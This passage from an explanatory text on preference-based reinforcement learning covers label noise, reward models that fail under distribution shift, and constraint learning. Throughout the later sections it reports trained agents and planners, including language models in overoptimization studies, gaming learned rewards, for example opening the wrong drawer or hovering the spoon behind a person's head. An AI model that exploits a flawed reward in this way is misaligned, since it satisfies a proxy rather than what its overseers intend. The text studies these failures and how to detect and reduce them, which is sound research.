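| Large difference in joint force | 642 | 600 | 114 | 135 |
| Close predicted returns | 550 | 673 | 2 | 188 |
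| Similar clips with close predicted returns | 562 | 672 | 0 | 280 |

RIME did worst when the wrong labels were on pairs that the reward model could not separate. For such a pair, the model gives each label a probability near 50%, so a wrong label has a loss of only about 0.7, and a filter that removes labels with high losses will usually keep it.

With RIME, feature-dependent noise led to a lower average return than random noise in 83% of comparisons on three walking and running tasks when 10% of labels were wrong. The share was 46% when 20% of labels were wrong, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On three robot-arm tasks with 10% of labels wrong, feature-dependent noise led to a lower average return in all 15 comparisons. Many of the differences were small, and each average came from five runs that varied widely. For one of the combined rules, the team tried several mixtures for each task and error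 rate and reported the most damaging one. This made that kind of noise look harder to handle than it would have with a mixture chosen in advance.

The paper's abstract claims that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. Li and colleagues report that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. For feature-dependent noise, their published final returns give lower figures of 86%, 46% and 29%. Comparing RIME with the best of three other methods also puts it at a disadvantage. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher final return in 54 of 84 cases with feature-dependent noise and in 8 of 12 with random noise. The filter therefore helped more often than not, but it made the agent less reliable on the running task.

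Feature-dependent noise can also be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 VL models, which can interpret images, compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model's answers contradicted the true reward 46% of the time, but the agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's errors were on similar pictures, where a wrong answer does little damage. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, the models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and no agent learned the task.

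If engineers know which pairs mislead people, they can give those labels less weight. Li and colleagues tested this on the walker with noise in the labels for similar clips. Dropping the pairs with the most similar clips, in proportion to the known error rate, consistently worked better than using RIME alone. When the error rate was unknown, keeping only the half of the pairs with the least similar clips still helped if 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. For the cart, engineers would drop comparisons filmed on dark floors, once they had found that darkness was the problem.

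### The Adroit pen labels

Real human labels can contradict a benchmark's reward more often than any of these simulations assume. Yang and colleagues checked human comparisons for two pen-turning datasets from Adroit, a group of simulated robot-hand tasks. The labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on the other, while guessing would give 50%. With 100 comparisons in a dataset, the 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 70% and 45% to 65%, so the labels may have had almost no relation to the benchmark reward.

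Yang and colleagues interpret the contradictions as noise and conclude that poor labels limited their method on these tasks. In their separate test on the four-legged robot, all the preference-based methods got worse as the share of reversed labels approached 50%.

The people may instead have judged by criteria that the benchmark reward leaves out, such as whether the hand has a secure grip or moves smoothly. Benchmark rewards do miss things people care about, such as whether a simulated walker uses both legs. If so, a contradiction shows only that the person's criteria differed from those in the benchmark reward.

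Rajaram and colleagues, who used labels from the same collection, provide some evidence against this. They say the collection's instructions to labellers closely matched the benchmark rewards, but their example is a hopping robot, and the match may be weaker for a hand turning a pen. Many of the pen clips may also have had nearly equal returns, in which case even careful labellers would pick the clip with the lower return about half the time.

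The agents' results don't settle the question. Yang and colleagues' method did fairly well on both datasets by the benchmark's own measure, but the recordings may already have contained enough good behaviour for a method to do well even with uninformative labels. Asking the same people about the same pairs again would be a better test. If they gave the same answers, they were probably following some criterion, and the next step would be to ask what it was. If their answers matched only about half the time, noise would be the better explanation.

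### Checking for noise in practice

The cart's engineers set aside 90 comparisons for repeated questions. If a supervisor gives a wrong answer with probability $e$ each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability

$$1-2e(1-e)$$

An agreement rate of 82% therefore corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and 68% to an error rate of 20%. With 90 repeats, the measured rate is accurate to within about eight percentage points. Rajaram and colleagues cite research in which labellers disagreed about 25% of the time. If independent slips caused all of that disagreement, each person's error rate would be about 15%. Engineers should give some repeats to the same supervisor and others to a different one, because supervisors who agree with themselves much more than with one another probably have different priorities.

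The engineers should then check how agreement changes with the size of the difference between the clips. They can do this with pairs of dry trips, whose difference in length is easy to measure. The table compares the agreement expected if supervisors follow the Bradley–Terry model with the agreement expected if they always know which trip is better but click the wrong one 10% of the time.

| Difference in return | Agreement if errors come from near-ties | Agreement if errors are random slips |
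|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 53% | 82% |
| 1 point | 61% | 82% |
| 2 points | 79% | 82% |
| 4 points | 96% | 82% |

Low agreement on pairs with a small difference is normal and does little harm. If agreement stays well below 100% on pairs with a large difference, the supervisors may be rushing or the instructions may be unclear.

Someone should also watch the disputed clips and look for common features, such as a dark floor or a particular supervisor. It helps to show the supervisors the whole trip, or a view from another camera, and ask them to answer again. If they now agree, the original clip left out something they needed to see, and the engineers should change the clips before collecting more labels. If they still disagree, the managers have to decide whose priorities the cart should follow.

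These checks cover only behaviour that people have labelled, and the engineers can't find a mistake that every supervisor makes by reviewing disagreements. To find such mistakes, they should also pick some clips on which everyone agreed and compare the labels with a separate record, such as readings from a moisture sensor on the cart.

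## When the agent leaves the behaviour people judged

Engineers fit a reward to clips of the agent's past behaviour, then train the agent to maximise that reward. This training often leads to behaviour that few or none of the clips showed. The difference, which researchers call distribution shift, can cause reward hacking even if people labelled every clip correctly.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

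Suppose the cart's learned reward is wrong by an average of 0.01 points per step over the labelled clips. The reward could be wrong by 10 points per step in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data and exact everywhere else, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Of the 9,720 steps in the 810 usable comparisons, about ten would come from this region, which is less than two clips' worth. The 298 held-out comparisons would contain three or four such steps, too few to expose the error.

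Suppose the region is a strip of floor behind the charging station, and the reward there is 10 points too high. One step on the strip earns about as much as a whole trip by the detour, so the agent learns to stay on the strip. If it spends half its steps there, the average error over its behaviour is 5 points per step, 500 times what the engineers measured. If the reward were 10 points too low instead, the agent would avoid the strip, so the error would usually do little harm.

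In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the reward model has low error on the data but a policy trained on that model falls far short of the best achievable return. They show that, for many reward-learning methods, large classes of realistic datasets allow this failure. In their online summary of the paper, they note that the analysis is worst-case and that neural networks often do better than the worst case.

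Three faults can give the wrong behaviour a high score.

| Fault | Example with the cart | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Too little coverage | No clip shows the strip behind the charging station, so the reward there is arbitrary | The agent goes to places that are missing from the clips, and reward models fitted to different resamples often disagree there |
| A correlated feature | All the wet clips come from an aisle with a blue floor, and the reward penalises blue | Held-out accuracy is high and the reward models agree, but the score changes when someone changes only the colour |
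| Optimisation that magnifies small errors | Many routes are about equally good, and the agent picks the one with the most inflated score | The true return falls as training or search becomes stronger, although a gentler search with the same reward works |

### Too little coverage

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, built a small environment with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earned its true reward by staying in the inner room. It soon spent most of its time there, so the simulated judge saw few clips of the outer room. A neural network fitted to the judge's answers then wrongly gave high rewards to some states in the outer room.

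The original agent still did well. The fault appeared when the team calculated new policies from the finished reward. Some were much better than the original agent, but almost as many were much worse, with returns close to zero. A new policy went to the outer room only when the false rewards there were higher than any reward in the inner room.

A learned cost function can have similar gaps, in which case the agent may treat unfamiliar danger as safe.

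### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

More clips of the same kind do not help a reward model distinguish between two features that always change together. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people care about. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted each reward to 52,326 comparisons, labelled using the true reward, and made sure the reward model's inputs included everything it needed.

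| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forwards reduced its distance to the mouth in most of the data. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward is highest when the spoon is behind the person's head.

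Tien and colleagues also checked whether the training algorithm had caused the failure. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failed policy an average return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself. This check is useful because an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training and agents learn to run right whether or not the coin is there.

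Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved performance, almost in proportion to the number removed. The true reward in the reaching task depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. With these inputs included, the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of performance throughout. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies, and in some cases higher accuracy went with worse performance.

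A misplaced reward can also stay hidden until the surroundings change. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one in the training grid world. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, suggested that the learned reward depended on a different feature from the true one. In a new grid world, the same reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of 0. For the cart, engineers could give the reward model pictures of the same aisle wet and dry, and of the same wet floor in two colours.

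### CriticHack and the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that a robot can start to succeed at its task more often while also making a particular mistake more often. They used Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and the team counted how often the robot opened the upper one and failed the task.

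They trained five policies with Robometer's score as the reward, five with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, and three with a corrected score. They ran each policy on the same 512 simulated trials, and later ran three policies per reward on a physical robot, with 120 trials per reward.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
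|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time.

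The wrong drawer did not have to outscore the right one for the mistake to spread. If training maximises the average score $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best resulting policy produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the starting policy's trials, the mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With $\beta$ = 0.5, and treating every trial of a given type as having the mean score, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Training replaces low-scoring failures with both kinds of high-scoring behaviour.

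Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training. Engineers run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the mean score of the mistake with the mean score of the behaviour it could replace. If the mistake scores higher, they should expect training to make it more common. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven the team made its prediction before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of wrong cubes from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and removed the mistake in the other two.

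To correct the score, the software returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. The robot could then no longer raise its score by opening the wrong drawer. This correction needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator in which software can move objects after the robot has acted, and engineers who already know which mistake to look for. The evidence comes from two tasks.

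### Optimisation that magnifies small errors

Even a reward with small, random errors becomes unreliable when software uses it to choose among many options, and searching more options inflates the best score further. Suppose 16 routes all have a true return of 10, and their learned scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 11.8 on average. With 256 routes, it will be about 12.8, although every route's true return is still 10.

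*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models. The experiment needed more labels than people could reasonably supply, so a fixed "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating several answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

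The researchers plotted the gold score against the distance between the trained policy and the starting one. They measured this as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce its behaviour than the old one was. For example, if a cart that used a route on 1% of trips now uses it every time, the KL divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and $d$ is about 2.1. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

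$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back to zero at 7.4. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to a distance of about 20, so a modest improvement in the proxy could allow much more optimisation.

Training a policy directly on comparisons does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by another model's verdicts and found that the same formula fitted language models trained without a separate reward model. It remains unclear how many comparisons an engineer needs to delay the fall in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but did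 not find a clear law for its effect.

### Planners that exploit human preferences

Robots can exploit a reward without any further training. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a planner that generates 256 short action sequences at every step, each a random variation on what a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour would do. The planner scores each sequence with a learned reward and takes the first action of their weighted average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring sequences. The planner predicted outcomes with the real simulator, so prediction errors could not explain a bad result.

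The comparisons for two running robots came from crowd workers. For the robot arm, they came from a simulated judge or from the two researchers, who labelled clips without knowing which was better. The table shows average true returns.

| Task and labels | Starting policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged-style runner (HalfCheetah), 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
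| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search with a learned reward lowered the true return in every row. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. On the hopper, hard search did worse than the starting policy even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, which was too short to predict falls. But in a window-opening task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels tested.

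The human labels for the drawer agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, and the reward fitted to them had the highest held-out accuracy of any in the study. The trouble seems to have come from the 55 of 300 pairs the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but it never did when they kept only the pairs the person had decided, also in their true order. The planner mostly chooses among similar sequences, so it depends on the distinctions that people find difficult.

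Held-out accuracy does not measure this ability. One reward for the drawer task was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's sequences correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. On the hopper, the correlation was 0.08 for individual steps in the labelled data but 0.66 for the planner's sequences.

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how far it is safe to search. Give each of $N$ plans an initial weight of 1, and let $w_i$ be its weight after the search, with the average still 1. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the plans, the planner can guarantee a true gain of only

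$$\text{estimated gain}-\sigma s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}$$

Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The top plan scores about 2.8 above average, but $s$ is 16, so its true result could be 5.2 below average. Averaging the best quarter of the plans gives an estimated gain of only 1.27, but $s$ is 1.73, so the true gain is at least 0.40. This guarantee covers the choice among plans at one moment, but not the long-term consequences of that choice, such as the hopper's falls.

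These results come from simulations with small networks, and most figures average ten or 20 runs.

### Testing the trained agent and the reward

The most direct test is to ask people to judge the final policy. They should watch randomly chosen new trips, some of them in full, without seeing the learned scores. If the cart makes a serious mistake on 2% of trips, a sample of 30 trips has a 45% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance.

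At least some of the judges should be people who did not supply the original labels. One of the two researchers ranked 100 pairs of the drawer planner's sequences to check a reward fitted to that same researcher's labels. With those rankings, the planner relied on the reward too much and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and opened the drawer in all ten.

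**Retraining from scratch.** An agent may end up with a good policy even if the final reward is bad, because it also learned from earlier versions of the reward. Engineers can test the final reward by freezing it, training a new agent on it from a random starting point and judging the result. McKinney and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, varying the original agent's training from one to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the original agent trained for longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

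In the longest runs, most of the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to distinguish good from excellent running but gave little guidance to an agent that could not yet run. They did not find this effect in their small grid-like environments, so it may depend on the task. A warehouse that wants to train a new cart with the same reward should keep some comparisons of bad driving, even after its first cart has improved.

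**Distances between rewards.** Researchers can also compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent. Subtracting the two functions would be misleading, because rewards on different scales can lead to the same behaviour. So can rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both differences. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out, the first step converts each reward to a standard form:

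$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows, and $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. The second step finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

$$\text{EPIC distance}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In experiments, it predicted how well agents would do after training on a learned reward, even in environments the researchers had not used to calculate it.

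*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the EPIC distance depends on which states are sampled. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is identical except for an unrelated error of 10 points in one region. Without the shaping correction, the distance is about 0.15 if that region makes up 0.1% of the sample and 0.63 if it makes up half. Engineers should therefore include states that the trained agent visits. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every sampled step, so a sample of only unfinished trips would not reveal the error that makes the cart circle forever.

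*STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework for such distances. Each distance removes differences that do not matter, puts the rewards on a common scale and measures the remaining difference. The paper compares dozens of versions and finds that versions of EPIC give quite different results when only the scaling and measuring steps vary. All these distances need a second reward, so they are mainly useful in research, where the true reward is available. A warehouse could use one, though, to compare rewards fitted to two groups of supervisors.

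### Collecting labels where the agent goes

Asking people about the agent's current behaviour directly addresses lack of coverage, which caused the endless rallies in Pong when researchers collected every label in advance. Bakshi and Bose measured the benefit on the drawer task, with the number of simulated labels fixed at 500. When they used half the labels on the planner's own behaviour, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also used several reward models cautiously, it rose to 975, about the same as with 2,000 labels on older recordings.

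New labels correct a mistake only after the agent has made it, which may be unacceptable near people. The clips must also show the mistake. If the wet floor looks the same as the dry one on camera, more clips of the current policy will not help. Engineers have to balance current clips against old ones. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest comparisons on Atari, which suits an agent in training but could make the reward worse for retraining.

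### Caution where reward models disagree

An ensemble of reward models can help detect unfamiliar behaviour if the models' predictions differ on it. In the two-room environment, averaging five reward models was enough for every new policy to do at least as well as the original agent. When one model gave a false reward, the others usually did not, so the average was lower.

A more cautious method subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average. If five models score a step on the unfamiliar strip at 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the cautious score is −2. On the drawer task with 500 simulated labels, Bakshi and Bose found that this method raised the return from 504 to 801, and the agent opened the drawer in all ten runs. With the human labels, it opened the drawer in only one run of ten. The disagreement between models understated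 the spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because models fitted to the same labels share many mistakes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also reduces the reward where several human ratings of the same step disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but the ratings came from simulated annotators. The method assumes that large errors occur where the models or the annotators are uncertain, which does not hold for a reward that consistently penalises blue floors.

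### Staying close to a reference policy

Engineers can limit how far training moves the agent from a policy whose behaviour they already know. This keeps the agent where the labels are more informative, but it also limits improvement. The right limit depends on how good the reward is, which engineers usually do not know.

Bakshi and Bose estimated the learned reward's correlation with the true return from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own sequences. If the reward puts a share $c$ of the pairs in the right order, the estimate is $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. With 75 correct pairs, this is 0.71, and the planner searches moderately. With 50 or fewer, it does not search. When the rankings came from the true return, this rule kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, and every run succeeded. But it was too cautious on the window task, where more search would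 have helped.

Keeping the agent close to its starting policy does not correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In the CriticHack drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose steadily with distance from the starting policy, so gentler training only delayed them. The starting policy already made the mistake on 14% of trials, which gave training many examples to reinforce.

### Robust optimisation over correlated proxies

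Robust methods treat the reward in use as one of many that could be correct. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward has correlation $r$ with the available proxy reward over the behaviour of a reference policy. They then look for the policy that performs best under the least favourable reward that meets this condition.

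An earlier method, ORPO, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The new method derives its penalty from the worst case. Let $\bar R$ be the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let $\chi^2$ measure how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The guaranteed improvement in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is

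$$r\bar R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar R^2}$$

For example, suppose the existing cart takes the detour on 80% of trips, and the shortcut and a service corridor on 10% each. Treat each trip as one step, and let the proxy score both the shortcut and the corridor 2 standard deviations above average. For a policy that always takes the corridor, $\chi^2$ is 9. If $r$ is 0.8, the policy is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.26. If $r$ is 0.5, it could be 0.94 worse. Splitting trips equally between the corridor and the shortcut lowers $\chi^2$ to 4 and removes the penalty, because the proxy cannot be wrong about both in the same direction without reducing the correlation.

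Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic rules, insulin doses, a gardening grid world and a language model. It had better worst-case returns than ORPO, but this comparison favours the method because it maximises worst-case return. Its true returns were competitive. In the language model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy.

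The guarantee does not cover states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. When calculating returns, the researchers excluded trajectories that reached such states, and they reported how often these trajectories occurred. Engineers also have to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they acknowledged that there is no established way to choose.

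### Repairing a hand-written reward

The cart's engineers already have a formula that is mostly right, so they could use comparisons to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction $g$. Each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects human comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits $g$.

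The fit minimises three terms:

$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau^1)^2+g(\tau^2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau^{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

The first is the usual loss for predicting people's choices. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the original formula already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the formula ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the trajectory that people preferred.

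The cart's formula gives the shortcut 12 points and the detour 10, but supervisors usually choose the detour. Raising the detour's score by 4 points or lowering the shortcut's by 4 would explain their answers equally well. The third term favours lowering the shortcut's score, on the assumption that hand-written rewards more often score bad behaviour too high than good behaviour too low. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so enough answers can outweigh this assumption.

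The researchers tested the method with simulated labels on four of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used, leaving out the language model. After the first round of comparisons, none of the alternatives significantly outperformed the method. These alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and training on the original formula with a limit on distance from the reference policy. The method also surpassed the reference policy in all four tasks. Each result averages three runs. Both the choice of comparisons and the extra terms in the loss mattered. With the ordinary loss, the correction sometimes raised the reward for bad actions that the reference policy took.

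The repaired rewards also passed a retraining test with new random starting points. Training for longer gave the same or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks. On the insulin task, it eventually made the patient's results worse, so a repaired reward still needs retesting whenever engineers train for longer.

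## Learning constraints from labels and comparisons

Even with a repaired reward, the cart can still drive across wet floor if doing so shortens its route enough. If the managers want to limit how much it drives on wet floor, the engineers have to learn a cost function and a threshold. They can learn most of the cost function from comparisons, but they need a different kind of feedback to learn the threshold.

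### Locating the threshold

Suppose the supervisors now compare trips for safety alone and judge the detour safer than the shortcut in 88 of 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model works for costs as it does for rewards, except that people prefer the lower total. Fitting it makes the shortcut's cost about 2 higher than the detour's, but does not show whether either cost is above the threshold. Each row of this table predicts the supervisors' answers equally well.

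| Cost of the detour | Cost of the shortcut | Trips allowed with a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | Both |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | Only the detour |
| 1 | 3 | Neither |

More comparisons would measure the gap more precisely but could not distinguish between the rows. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding the same amount to both options changes the absolute level but leaves every comparison unchanged. They also describe a limit that avoids this problem by requiring a certain improvement over an existing policy. For example, the warehouse could require a new cart to be at least as safe as the old one. Comparisons would be enough to fit that limit, but the new cart may be dangerous if the old one is.

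For an absolute limit, someone has to say which trips are acceptable. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat a safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly at the threshold. They fix the learned cost of that trajectory at 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$\hat P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau)}}$$

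If 82 of 100 labels for the detour are "safe" and 38 of 100 labels for the shortcut are "safe", the fitted costs are about −1.5 and 0.5, so the labels identify the middle row.

When a constraint limits average cost, a cost model can put every trip on the correct side of the threshold and still give the wrong result for the policy. Suppose the threshold is 2, and a policy produces nine trips with a true cost of 0 and one with a true cost of 30. The average is 3, so the policy violates the constraint. A cost model with a threshold of 0 that gives the nine trips −1 each and the tenth 5 ranks and classifies them all correctly. But its average is −0.4, which is below its threshold, so training would accept the policy.

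### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Once there is a cost function, the usual way to enforce the threshold is to combine return and cost into one score and adjust the weight on cost during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score every step with the reward function and the cost function.
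3. Adjust the policy to increase return minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Change $\lambda$ according to how far the average cost $\bar C$ is from the threshold $\kappa$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\bar C-\kappa)\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the constraint and falls when the cost is below the limit. It never goes below 0, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost.

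In the cart example, the original returns are 12 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour, each crossing has a cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.25. We set $\alpha$ to 1 and assume the agent finds the best route for the current multiplier before each update.

| $\lambda$ | Shortcut's score, $12-\lambda$ | Detour's score | Route taken | Average cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | Shortcut | 1 | 0.75 |
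| 0.75 | 11.25 | 10 | Shortcut | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 10 | Shortcut | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 9.75 | 10 | Detour | 0 | 2 |

At a multiplier of 2, the routes score equally. If the cart then takes the shortcut on a quarter of its trips, its average cost equals the threshold and the multiplier stops changing. With any other mixture, the multiplier moves away from 2 and the agent must adjust again. The final policy's cost can be slightly above or below the threshold, so engineers should measure it over many runs before using the policy.

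Both robot-control methods below use PPO-Lagrangian, a policy-gradient algorithm with this kind of multiplier. Li and colleagues prove that their version converges to a locally optimal policy if the cost model learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The proof applies to the learned constraint, so an agent that meets all its conditions can still violate the true constraint.

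### RLSF

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that engineers already know the reward and the threshold and need only the cost function. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), gives every step a cost of 0 or 1. A judge watches a whole trajectory, the software divides it into segments, and the judge labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step.

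The direct way to fit such labels is to multiply together the probabilities that each step is safe. This breaks down for long segments. If each of 500 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is only 0.7%, and Chirra and colleagues found that the training signal quickly vanished or exploded. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains a network to classify single steps. With enough data, the estimated chance that a step is safe becomes

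$$\hat p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

where the two $d$ terms count how often the step occurs in segments with each label. The step gets a cost of 1 if this chance is below one half.

Suppose all the cart's trips share their first 30 metres, and supervisors label whole trips. If 60% of the trips cross the water, then 60% of the labels covering each shared metre are unsafe, so each of those metres gets a cost of 1. A detour trip then has a cost of 30 even though it never touches the water. Labelling six-metre segments instead would fix this, because the segments near the start would be labelled safe, but a 100-metre trip would need 17 labels instead of one.

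The errors only overestimate cost. An unsafe step can occur only in unsafe segments, so it always gets a cost of 1, but some safe steps also get a cost of 1 because they appear in unsafe segments. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that satisfies the learned constraint also satisfies the true one. This guarantee requires correct labels and feedback on every step the agent can take. It no longer holds if a supervisor misses the water on a dark floor, and it may also fail if the neural network makes an error.

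**Choosing trajectories to label.** RLSF collects labels when the agent does something new. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code, and counts how often each code has appeared in labelled trajectories. If a trajectory contains enough states with a count of zero, RLSF sends it to the judge. Queries become rarer as the agent shows less new behaviour, so engineers don't need to schedule them. In a test averaged over three runs, this method worked better with about 1,950 queries than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty did with 2,000.

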